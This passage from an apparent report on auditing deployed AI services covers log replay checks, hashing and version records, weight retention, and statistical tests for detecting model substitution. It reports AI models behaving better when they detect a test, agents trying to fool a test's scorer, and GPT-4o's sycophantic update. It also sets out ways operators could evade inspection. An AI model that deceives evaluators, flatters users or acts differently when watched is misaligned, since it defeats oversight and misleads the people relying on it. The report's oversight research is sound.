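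The choice of acceptable set-ups makes a considerable difference. Running the model on different serving software was legitimate, but it produced a higher average score than the compressed weights did. The researchers left it out of their main threshold because they considered its differences too large to accept as rounding. A regulator should choose the acceptable set-ups before seeing the company's results. Otherwise, the company will have a strong incentive to argue for a wider range.

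Cankaya objects to any approximate matching because a dishonest operator can hide changes within whatever tolerance the inspector allows. This is a serious concern when rival governments check each other's data centres, which is the case Cankaya has in mind. For a complaint about a city's chatbot, a small tolerance seems a reasonable risk because it lets the check work on different hardware.

A high match rate alone is weak evidence, since most tokens in ordinary prose are easy to predict. With the wrong seed, 76 to 85 per cent of tokens still matched, depending on the model. The scores distinguish the right seed from a wrong one much better, and 100 tokens were enough to recognise a wrong seed almost every time on Qwen3-30B-A3B. However, those tokens were drawn at random from many answers, so a single answer of 100 tokens may be less informative.

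Even a perfect match does not prove that the chatbot generated the answer on 3 March. A dishonest contractor could run the old system with new seeds until it gave the right deadline, then put that answer and its seed into the log. The new entry would pass because the model did generate it. To prevent this, the service could calculate each seed from the request number and send the regulator a hash of each log entry the same day.

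*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool for safety engineers that keeps a record of this kind. It stores the model, temperature and seed for each run. It also stores hashes of every prompt and response, because the same seed may not give the same text with another provider. By default the tool keeps only the hashes, not the text. This protects privacy, but an inspector cannot replay a run unless somebody also keeps the text.

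### What the city needed to keep on 3 March

For the benefits chatbot, a Token-DiFR check would need the following records for each time the model ran, including any runs that sorted the question or checked the draft.

| Record | Why the inspector needs it | What the city has |
|---|---|---|
| Complete input, with the system prompt, earlier messages, retrieved passages and markers between turns | Every score depends on it | The question and the titles of the retrieved pages |
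| The model's output before any filter changed it | The check compares it token by token | The final answer |
| Exact version of the weights | Another version gives other scores | A product name |
| Temperature, any limits on which tokens the software may pick, and the sampling method | They determine how scores become tokens | Nothing |
| Seed | It reproduces the random numbers | Nothing |
| GPU type, number format and software versions | They determine how much rounding to expect | Nothing |

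To regenerate the text exactly from an ordinary service, the inspector would also need to know the batch sizes and how the cloud company divided the work between GPUs. The city could have recorded the first part of the list through its contractor, but only the model company and the cloud company could have supplied the rest. Karvonen and colleagues also did not test *speculative decoding*, a common way to speed up a service in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. A service that uses it would have to record which tokens the large model accepted.

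#### If the seed is missing

Suppose the model company identifies the weights and lets the inspector run them, and the contractor finds everything except the seed. The inspector can't check whether the chatbot had to write "two", but can calculate how likely it was. Karvonen and colleagues suggest using the *cross-entropy*, which for a token of probability p is −ln p. If "two" had a probability of 0.3, the cross-entropy is 1.2 and the log entry is unremarkable. If it had a probability of one in a million, the cross-entropy is 13.8, and the inspector should ask whether the log, the input or the model is the wrong one.

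The average cross-entropy over many answers can also reveal a compressed model, but it may need five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR and is easier to cheat. In one test, the researchers adjusted a compressed model's temperature until its average cross-entropy matched the original's, and the check then did little better than guessing.

The inspector can still compare answers given with and without the old page to find out whether it caused the error. A seed would add little to that test, but it would matter more if the contractor claimed that somebody had tampered with the log.

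If the chatbot used greedy decoding, the inspector doesn't need a seed. When the trusted copy recomputes the scores, each recorded token should have the highest score, or very nearly the highest.

#### If part of the input is missing

A missing input is more serious than a missing seed. The claimant may have given the date of her refusal letter in a message that is now lost. If so, a different answer on replay is not evidence that the log is false.

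The inspector can try several plausible versions of the conversation, with and without the date, and see how much the results vary. If the old page leads to "two months" in most runs of every version and the corrected page almost never does, the lost message probably made no difference. But if the old page gives the wrong deadline in 5 per cent of runs with one version and 80 per cent with another, the inspector cannot say why this claimant got it. If the log is genuine, it still proves that she got the wrong deadline, and her complaint doesn't depend on anyone reproducing the answer.

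## Versions, updates and retained copies

By 20 April the city's chatbot has a new prompt, a newer scaffold and a corrected page on appeals, but the same name and web address as on 3 March. If an inspector had taken a sample in February, it would be hard to say whether that sample was still a sample of the same product. Regulators of slot machines, cars and medical devices have already faced this problem with other software. They differ mainly in how much change they accept before treating a product as new.

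### Hashes of slot machine software

Altered software can rig a slot machine without any outward sign. Gaming regulators therefore compare the program in the machine with the one they approved, using a *cryptographic hash*. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, so a regulator can publish the hash of an approved program without revealing the program itself.

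GLI (2023), a laboratory that tests gaming machines for regulators, calculates a hash of each program it certifies. A regulator can recalculate the hash on the casino floor and see whether the two match, though GLI admits this is slow when there are many machines. The Washington State Gambling Commission takes its own hashes when it approves software, so that regulators can check the copies casinos receive (*EagleCheck and manufacturer signature list downloads*). It uses SHA-1 and MD5, older functions for which researchers can construct two different files with the same hash. A dishonest supplier could submit one file for approval and install the other. The commission's checking tool also supports SHA-256, which is the better choice.

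Some gaming regulators require machines to check their own software. Missouri's rule, *Mo. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 45-5.192*, requires newer machines to check their critical programs on demand, within 20 minutes and without a restart. In Ontario, *Verification of Critical Game Software*, from the provincial gaming regulator AGCO, requires critical software that fails its own check to stop safely and notify the operator. The result must go into a report that nobody can alter. AGCO's *Self-Authentication of Gaming Software on the Server* also requires slot machine servers, the closest equivalent in gaming to an AI service, to detect unauthorised changes to their critical software.

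A machine rigged to pass inspection could store the approved hash and return it at every check. The Kansas Administrative Regulations address this with random seeds. The state's central computer must keep either a copy of each game's software or a table of at least five precalculated results, each made with a different seed and replaced daily. Mixing the seed into the calculation changes the correct result, so the machine has to calculate it afresh from the actual program.

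An inspector could adapt this method for model weights. On one visit to the company, the inspector would calculate a few dozen seeded hashes of the weights file and take away only the results. Months later, the inspector would reveal one seed and ask the company to calculate that hash again. A matching result would show that the company still had the same file, but not that it was using that file to serve the public.

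### A hash of the weights and a hash of the service

Hashing weights is simple because they are a large file that stays the same. Hashing a terabyte at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes, which would meet even Missouri's limit.

A hash only shows whether two files are identical. If an engineer saves the weights in another file format, the hash changes even though every weight is the same. It also changes if the company rounds the weights to save memory, which may alter some answers, or retrains the model to be more flattering, which will alter many. The hash doesn't show which of these happened or how the company made the model. Hatta points out that someone who has only the weights cannot check whether the developer's disclosed training procedure produced them.

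The city could try to extend the method to the whole chatbot. The contractor would hash the prompt, filters and scaffold, the city would hash its web pages, and the model and cloud companies would hash their own parts. Somebody would then hash a list of all these hashes to get one identifier for the entire service.

That identifier would change too often to be much use as a test of identity. The documents behind GOV.UK Chat change daily, so its identifier would rarely last longer than a day. Correcting a comma on a page about parking permits would change it just as much as a new appeal deadline would. The city also could not check the hashes the other companies supplied, and nobody can hash a live search engine. Even if every hash matched, chance or server load could still change an answer.

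A hash can also reveal secret text if the text is short. Someone who suspects that a filter blocks anything scoring above 0.8 can hash that setting, compare the result with the published hash, and try 0.7 if it doesn't match. The contractor can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it, and giving the string only to the inspector.

### Identification numbers for cars

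Car regulators identify software at two levels. *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) covers vehicles whose software the manufacturer can update. It provides for an identification number, the RXSWIN, that represents all the software relevant to one kind of approval, such as the approval for steering. The manufacturer must change the number when an update leads to a new approval or an extension of the old one. A smaller update can leave the number unchanged.

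For every number, the manufacturer must also keep an auditable register of the software before and after each update, including each program's version and a hash or similar check. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port to see which approval applies, then use the register to identify the exact software. The documents supporting an approval must remain available for at least ten years after production of that type of vehicle ends.

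These details come from the original text, and the rules on the numbers have since changed. A United Nations notice, *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026), made amendments binding from 4 June 2026. They update how manufacturers implement the numbers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). On one working paper's interpretation, summarised in *UN R156*, the new text requires a number for every approval that the manufacturer assesses when it updates cars already on the road, unless it plans no updates to that system. Officials are still working on how to number approvals that software updates extend. According to a November 2025 action plan, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, vehicles must comply at specific points in time, not only when they first go on sale.

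Two levels of identification would suit an AI service better than a single hash. The city could give its chatbot a number that changes only when the chatbot needs reassessment, and keep a detailed register under that number. However, unlike a carmaker, which knows what software it has put in each car, the city knows its model only by a product name.

### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices agree on future changes in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker's application includes a plan that describes the changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they may have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker needs no new submission for the changes it describes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note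 that other changes can still require one.

FDA slides on the policy define an authorised plan as a "technological characteristic" of the device. The approved product is then the device plus a range of permitted future versions. Suppose a plan lets the maker of a program that detects lung tumours retrain it on images from new scanners, provided it still finds 95 per cent of tumours in a fixed test. The retrained program has different weights and a different hash, but it is still the approved device. If the maker also trained it to detect heart disease, the plan would no longer cover it.

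This works because the program has a narrow task and a clear pass mark. A company that updates a general chatbot may be trying to improve its tone, memory and knowledge at once, and cannot list everything people will ask it. The FDA itself has been cautious. According to Healthcare Dive, an official said in November 2024 that the agency had authorised change plans but no adaptive AI devices, which keep learning while in use.

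### What a configuration record must contain

For an AI service, the equivalent of the carmaker's register is a configuration record. It has to cover parts that belong to several companies.

| Part | What identifies the version | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact version name and hash | Any rounded copy that also served the public |
| System prompt and filters | Full text or file, with its hash | Instructions that other code adds automatically |
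| Routing and scaffold | Release number and hash | Share of requests sent to each model; limits on steps and time |
| Retrieval corpus | Hashes of the pages and the index | Earlier text of each edited page; when the index took in the edit |
| Serving software | Software versions, type of chip and sampling settings | Company and region |
| Live search and outside tools | Provider and version of the interface | Saved results, because the inspector cannot hash the service |

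Each entry in the version record needs an exact start and end time, the reason for the change and the name of whoever made it. If only some users received a version, the record must also show which ones. Each logged answer should carry the identifier of the configuration that produced it. Otherwise, the inspector might know that two prompts were in use on 3 March but not which one produced the claimant's answer.

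The contractor can save each version of each part once, with its dates, and put the parts together when somebody asks for a particular day, so it does not have to copy everything after every small change. In the benefits case, the record would have shown that the city corrected its page on 12 March and when the correction reached the index.

The city cannot fill in the whole record alone. Its contracts would have to require the model and cloud companies to report their version identifiers and give notice of changes. A small city may have little bargaining power over a large model company, which is a good reason to require both by law.

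### When a change calls for a new sample

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a *substantial modification* needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. A system that goes on learning may change without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes beforehand and documented them, much as under the FDA's plans.

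The test is weaker than the FDA's in practice because many providers carry out the assessment themselves. A provider could write that it will "periodically replace the underlying model" and later argue that it had foreseen almost any change. It also has to judge whether a change affects compliance, which it often cannot know without testing a sample of the new version. If the model company changes the weights without telling the city, the change may never be assessed.

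The test may not apply to the benefits chatbot, because if the chatbot isn't high-risk, there was no first assessment to compare a change with. Even if there had been one, correcting a web page would hardly count as a substantial modification, although the correction probably changed the answer claimants got.

UN Regulation 156 requires a vehicle manufacturer to consider, for each update, whether its test results still cover the vehicle. This is a more useful question for an inspector, and the answer depends on the result. Once the city corrects the page, a finding that the chatbot gives the wrong appeal deadline no longer holds, but a finding that its filter lets through threats of violence probably still does. If the contractor then replaces the filter, only the finding about the filter needs a new sample.

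When the effect of a change is unclear, the inspector can repeat a small test. If the chatbot answers 300 randomly chosen questions about deadlines without a mistake, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such questions is still below 1 per cent. The questions should be new each time so that the contractor cannot prepare for them. A sample should expire after a set period even if the record shows no changes, because somebody may have failed to record one.

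### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind much of ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

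| Date in 2025 | Version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Earlier version | Original |
| 24 and 25 April | Both, during the rollout | Original |
| 26 and 27 April | New version | Original until late on Sunday the 27th |
| 28 and 29 April | Both, during the withdrawal | Revised |
| After the withdrawal | Earlier version | OpenAI did not explain whether it kept the revision |

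When OpenAI withdrew the update, free users got the earlier version back before paying users did, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Two inspectors using "GPT-4o" on the morning of 29 April could therefore have tested different models if one had a free account and the other a paid one. An inspector on 28 April might have tested the new model with a prompt that OpenAI had just rewritten to restrain it, and concluded that the complaints were exaggerated. OpenAI had finished withdrawing the faulty model by the end of the week.

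An inspector who tested ChatGPT on one random day a month would have had about a one in six chance of catching the update. An outsider would also have had trouble noticing the change. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch the previous May, all under the same name. It did not announce this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information.

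OpenAI's early explanation also shows a gap in the idea of a substantial modification. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. A provider that assessed the changes one at a time could have found none of them substantial.

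Getting a sample early would not have been enough either. OpenAI had the new model before anyone else, and its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the tests OpenAI required before release did not include one for sycophancy. A regulator who ran the same tests on 24 April would probably have passed the model. It became clear what to test for only after users complained, and by then an inspector would have needed a retained copy.

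### Reserve samples in medicine

Drug manufacturers have to keep such copies. Under US regulations (21 CFR 211.170), a company must keep a reserve sample from each batch, generally until a year after the batch expires. The sample must be at least twice the amount needed for the required tests, not counting a few such as sterility tests, and must stay in the container in which the company sells the drug or one very like it. If patients fall ill, investigators can test a sample from the batch those patients took, even if the company has since changed its process.

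One copy of an AI system is enough because testing does not use it up. The company would also have to keep the software around the weights, which is the equivalent of the container.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models that it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* mentions safety, research, the possible welfare of the models and users who value particular models. Inspection was not among the main reasons given. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz welcomes the promise but points out that it ends if the company does, and suggests that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the weights.

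A promise to keep every "model" may also not cover the versions an inspector needs. The name GPT-4o covered at least six versions in ChatGPT within a year. A company could keep only the last and honestly believe it had preserved GPT-4o. Inspectors are most likely to want the versions the company withdrew after a few days, which it has the least commercial reason to keep.

### The cost and risk of keeping every version

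Keeping weights is much cheaper than keeping a model available. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but did not shut down entirely. It has made no similar commitment for later models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

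Storing an old model costs far less than keeping it running. As a rough example, a model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up two terabytes. If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping one copy costs $480 a year. Running the model takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights. At $2 an hour per chip, that comes to $438,000 a year, but only $8,400 for the week that an inspector might need. A duty to retain old models could therefore let the company store them offline, as long as it can restore them within, say, two weeks of a request.

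Restoring an old system can still be difficult. Its software may need a type of chip that the cloud provider no longer offers, or an outside service that has closed. Companies would have to test their stored copies periodically to check that they still work, much as drug companies inspect their reserve samples for signs of deterioration.

Security is a stronger objection than cost. Every stored version is another file that someone could steal, and a company may have withdrawn a model because it was dangerous. Deleting the weights removes that risk if nobody else has a copy. Old document stores and user memories also raise a privacy problem. They may contain personal information that people have asked the company to erase, and a long retention period would keep it in storage for an inspection that may never happen.

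Without a duty to retain, though, a company that fixes a fault quickly also destroys the evidence of it, even if it acts in good faith. The people affected may not discover the harm for months. The claimant learned of hers only after the city had rejected her appeal, and by then the page and the prompt had changed. A retained copy can also help the company. If the contractor could show that its old scaffold gave the right deadline whenever it received the right page, it would have a good defence against the city.

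The AI Act requires less than this. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to keep technical documentation for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, but neither duty includes keeping a working copy of the system.

The case for a duty to keep copies seems strong for the small parts and weaker for the weights. Prompts, filter settings, scaffold code and the earlier text of public web pages cost almost nothing to store, so an operator could reasonably keep them for several years after their last use. User memories should be kept for a much shorter period, unless there is a complaint. Model companies should keep each version of the weights offline while it is in public use and for a fixed time afterwards, perhaps two years. When a company withdraws a version because it harmed people, the period should continue until the regulator has decided whether to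 investigate. If the weights are too dangerous to keep for that long, the regulator should be able to let the company delete them, but only after inspectors have had a chance to test them.

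## Testing whether the public service matches the sample

A retained copy helps an inspector only if it matches what the public was using. A company could hand over the wrong version by accident. While OpenAI was withdrawing its GPT-4o update, for example, an employee who was asked for "GPT-4o" could have made this mistake in good faith. The mismatch can also be deliberate, because a company that knows which copy the inspector will test has a reason to make that copy better than the product it sells.

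### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a summary by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The company admitted how the software worked when it pleaded guilty in 2017, and the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* gives the details.

In 2006, Volkswagen's managers realised that they could not build a diesel engine that met the new American limits on nitrogen oxides and would still sell well. Regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive without moving, and had published the exact pattern of speeds used in the test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised this pattern, so the car used its emissions controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where it sometimes emitted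 35 times the permitted amount. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's list of clues the software used, including the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

Some cars later developed faults, and the engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road. In 2013, a manager approved a more precise version that also checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, because nobody steers during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed it during maintenance in cars it had already sold, and told customers that the update would improve the cars.

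Volkswagen sold the same cars that it submitted for testing, so an inspector could have bought one anonymously from a dealer, put it on the rollers and watched it pass. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between emissions on the rollers and on the road by testing cars on the road instead. Two of the three cars they drove emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen still gave regulators false explanations for 17 months, until an employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that the cars behaved differently on the rollers.

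### Meta's leaderboard model

Meta's case was the reverse, because it used a special model in an ordinary test. On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. But the score came from an "experimental chat version" that nobody could download.

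That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the released model didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the leaderboard. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's response of 8 April, which criticised Meta for not making it clearer that the company had customised the ranked version to please voters. LMArena then tested the released model, which ranked below several older rivals.

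Meta had partly disclosed the difference by including the word "experimental" in its announcement. A company could likewise give an inspector a model truthfully labeled an "evaluation version", and the inspector might not think to ask how it differed from the product.

*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, from Arena (formerly LMArena), describes two safeguards against a company releasing a different model from the one tested. A company that wants an early score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena also marks such scores as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. The new votes are the better safeguard because they do not depend on the company keeping its promise.

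An inspector needs to obtain an AI service as a customer would and test it in a way that does not look like a test. Anyone who downloaded Llama 4 could find within days that it differed from the version Meta had submitted for ranking. However, buying a Volkswagen would not have exposed the company's emissions cheating unless the buyer also tested the car on the road.

### Models that recognise tests

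Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to recognise a test, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training includes many test-like tasks and rewards high scores on them. Tests also tend to look different from real requests. Their wording may be unusually tidy, or they may involve an invented company where it is suspiciously easy to commit fraud.

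By 2026, developers and outside testers had repeatedly seen models write in their reasoning that a task was probably a test, and some models behaved better when they wrote this. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face aimed to fool their test's scorer. It remains unclear how much recognising tests distorts results in general, because a model may recognise a test without writing so, and recognising one does not always change what it does.

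Comparing the sample with the public service cannot reveal whether the model behaves better when it detects a test. If both use the same weights, both will detect the test and their behaviour will match. The inspector can learn more by taking questions from logs of real conversations, or by removing details that might identify a question as a test and checking whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

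### Comparing a service with one reference copy

Suppose the inspector has a trusted reference copy of a model and wants to know whether the public service uses it. The service returns only text, without the seeds that a Token-DiFR check needs. The company running the service might save money by sending one request in ten to a cheaper model, and a single answer would rarely reveal this.

Asking the chatbot what it is does not help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, told three models in a system prompt that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models generally agreed. The researchers also tried greedy decoding, but answers from commercial services never exactly matched their own, so a test requiring an exact match would have flagged every provider as serving a different model.

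A *model equality test* compares many answers instead. One version, which Cai and colleagues explain, starts with a measure k of how similar two answers are, namely the number of positions at which they have the same token. If x and x′ are answers from the reference copy, and y and y′ are answers from the service, the test calculates

D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

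If the service uses the same model and settings as the sample, answers from the two sources should be about as similar to each other as answers from a single source are, so D should be close to zero. To decide whether D is too large, the inspector repeatedly pools the two sets of answers, splits them at random and recalculates D. If fewer than 5 per cent of the recalculated values are at least as large as the original, the inspector concludes that the two sources differ.

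Suppose the reference copy answers a one-word question about the appeal deadline with "one" 70 per cent of the time and "two" 30 per cent, while a substitute gives each answer half the time. D is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.08. If the provider uses the substitute for only a fifth of requests, D falls 25-fold, to 0.0032, because it depends on the square of the difference between the two sources. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, where a fifth of the answers came from a compressed version of the model, the test detected the substitution about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

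Even an honest provider may change the temperature, round the weights, add a default system prompt or penalize repetition. These choices change the text without changing the model, so the test needs a *composite null hypothesis*, one that includes the whole set of legitimate configurations.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, ran six existing tests on honest services that used the model Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations. Every test wrongly flagged the service in at least one configuration. When the provider switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, three tests, including the equality test, flagged the service every time.

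Collecting more data made false accusations more common. In Lu and colleagues' experiments with open-weight models, 23.7 per cent of honest services were falsely flagged after one batch of tasks, and 37 per cent after four, when each service was compared with a single configuration. A larger sample makes any real difference easier to detect, including a harmless one.

The inspector also cannot rely on a wider margin. On a standardised scale, three legitimate changes shifted a coding agent's behaviour by 4.6 to 13.5 units, while three altered copies of the model shifted it by only 1.7 to 3.1. With a margin wide enough to accept every legitimate service, the test detected none of the three altered copies and only about a quarter of all substitutes.

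### API-TAIL step by step

Mei, Tian and colleagues published a more careful test in *API-TAIL* (October 2026). They reasoned that a change of settings shifts all the answers together, while using a cheaper model for some requests produces individual answers that still look odd after that shift is removed. The test therefore removes the common shift and counts the answers that are still odd.

1. The inspector sends the service 200 different prompts and keeps one answer to each. The reference copy then reads each prompt and answer, and calculates the probability of every possible token at each position.

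2. Each token has a *surprisal* s, which is its cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is its probability. The reference copy also shows the average surprisal H to expect at that position, and its variance σ². Adding these up over the whole answer gives the score

   z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

   The score is therefore how much more surprising the answer is than expected, in standard deviations.

3. The inspector recalculates the scores at 151 temperatures, from 0.30 to 1.80, and keeps the temperature at which they add up to nearly zero. This *temperature alignment* absorbs the common shift, even when its cause was something other than temperature.

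4. The inspector counts the answers that still have a score above 3.

5. If the count exceeds a threshold, the service fails.

If "two" has a probability of 0.3 and "one" has 0.7, the surprisal of "two" is 1.20 and the expected surprisal is 0.61. "Two" therefore adds 0.59 to the numerator of the score, which is unremarkable for one word. But if the expected total surprisal for a whole answer is about 60, with a standard deviation of 10, and the actual total is 95, the score is 3.5 and the answer counts as odd.

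Mei and colleagues generated answers from the genuine model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they simulated 2,000 honest tests and found the number of odd answers that only 5 per cent of the tests exceeded. They set the threshold at the highest of these numbers, which was between 5 and 8 odd answers in 200, so that even the most unusual honest configuration should usually pass. An honest service would average only about 0.3 odd answers in 200 if the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, but alignment cannot remove every effect of penalties and system prompts.

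Without alignment, detection fell to zero in three of the four combinations of model and answer length that Mei and colleagues tested. The choice of legitimate configurations also matters. When they left out penalties, the service run by Qwen's own developer failed the test 27 per cent of the time on short answers.

### What API-TAIL caught and missed

Mei and colleagues tested 26 ordinary services that they considered honest, 17 offering Qwen3.8-27B and 9 offering Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false alarm rate was 6.9 per cent, and all but three services stayed below 1 per cent. They judged honesty from the providers' documentation and a short check that the temperature setting worked, so they could not be certain that every provider used the right model.

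They then simulated dishonest services by mixing the genuine model's answers with answers from commercial services running other models. The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect a service that answered 10 per cent of them with a substitute model.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 33% | 69% |
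| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

In 13 of the 16 settings, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time. Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model, was the hardest to detect. The test never detected it when using long answers from its developer's platform, even with 400 requests. But the test detected the same model from another provider 69 per cent of the time, so how a provider runs a substitute can matter as much as which substitute it uses. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a provider has not substituted a closely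 related model.

A regulator should treat a failed test as a reason to ask for the company's records, not as proof of fraud, because honest services can fail too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services use a substitute for a tenth of their requests, and the test detects 69 per cent of them, or about 35. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would also flag about 10 honest services. At 6.9 per cent, it would flag about 66, nearly twice the number of dishonest services detected. Repeating the test reduces the risk of a chance failure, but not of a failure caused by a legitimate setting that the inspector forgot to include.

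A system prompt is the clearest example of such a setting. One provider disclosed that it added its own prompt, and its service failed the test 79 per cent of the time on short answers and 99 per cent on long ones. The city's benefits chatbot would probably fail for the same reason. An inspector can improve on an outside researcher's test by obtaining the actual prompt and settings and calibrating the test to them. A shorter list of configurations may also lower the threshold, making real substitution easier to detect.

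The reference copy has to supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary. When Mei and colleagues used only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which is all that many services offer, detection of the main Qwen substitute on long answers fell from 69 to 8 per cent. An inspector who negotiates access to a reference copy on the company's servers should ask for all of these probabilities.

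The test is cheap to run. It needs 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, and two to eight minutes on one GPU. Mei and colleagues compared it with adapted versions of the equality test and a *rank test*, which checks whether the service's answer falls evenly among 100 reference answers to the same prompt. After calibration to the same legitimate configurations, neither of these tests detected 10 per cent substitution on short answers. But Mei and colleagues work for a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and adapted the other tests themselves, so an independent team should repeat the comparison before a regulator relies on it.

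### CertClaim's list of permitted configurations

CertClaim, from November 2026, is for services that write and edit programs. Some of its authors work for the AI company StepFun. CertClaim makes the list of permitted configurations part of the provider's claim, so "this is Qwen3.5-27B" becomes "this is Qwen3.5-27B in one of these nine configurations". The auditor runs the genuine model in each configuration, then gives the service similar tasks.

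CertClaim combines evidence about how the agent works, such as when it runs tests and how many steps it takes, with answers to separate questions called probes. For each configuration, it calculates p-values, each of which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the provider is honest. It flags the provider as dishonest only if it rules out every configuration.

All the evidence has to fit the same configuration. In this invented example, a provider secretly uses a compressed model:

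| Permitted configuration | p-value from behaviour | p-value from probes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Reasoning off | 0.001 | 0.50 |

The behaviour fits an honest service with reasoning on, and the probes fit one with reasoning off. The service would pass a test that allowed the two kinds of evidence to match different configurations. CertClaim instead takes the smaller p-value in each row and doubles it to correct for making two comparisons. The result is 0.002 in both rows, well below the usual limit of 0.05, so neither configuration explains both kinds of evidence and the service fails. When Lu and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B in a permitted configuration, CertClaim's rule caught it every time, while the looser rule caught it two-thirds of the time.

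In all 18 settings that Lu and colleagues tested, CertClaim's rate of false accusations was statistically compatible with its 5 per cent limit. Its average AUROC was 0.992, and no earlier method exceeded 0.77. However, it missed some models whose makers had blended the genuine weights with a small share of a closely related model's weights.

Choosing which configurations to list requires a judgement about what counts as the same product. CertClaim treats the 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B as a substitute, while API-TAIL includes 4-bit weights among its legitimate configurations. Both choices are defensible, but a regulator should decide before testing whether customers who paid for a model may receive a heavily compressed one.

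CertClaim also works on closed models such as Claude Opus 5.5, whose weights outsiders don't have. In that case, the auditor uses the model company's own service as the reference. This can expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest model company. To check the company itself, the inspector needs a reference copy whose identity somebody has checked separately.

If the provider cooperates, the inspector can plant a signal in the service instead of looking for natural differences. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the auditor assigns each model a secret set of words. A small addition to the model makes it use those words more often in the short reasoning summaries that some services show with their answers. The auditor then counts the words to identify the model. This leaves the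 answer almost unchanged, but it checks only the summary, so a dishonest provider could write the answer with another model. Hardware attestation, in which the chip provides evidence of what software it is running, could rule this out.

### Buying the service anonymously

In a declared inspection, the company hands over the reference copy, the prompts and the settings, and knows what the inspector is testing. An anonymous purchase gives the inspector only answers, but they are the answers customers get. EU inspectors may already acquire samples under a cover identity. It makes sense to buy first and declare the inspection afterwards, so that the company cannot prepare the service for the test.

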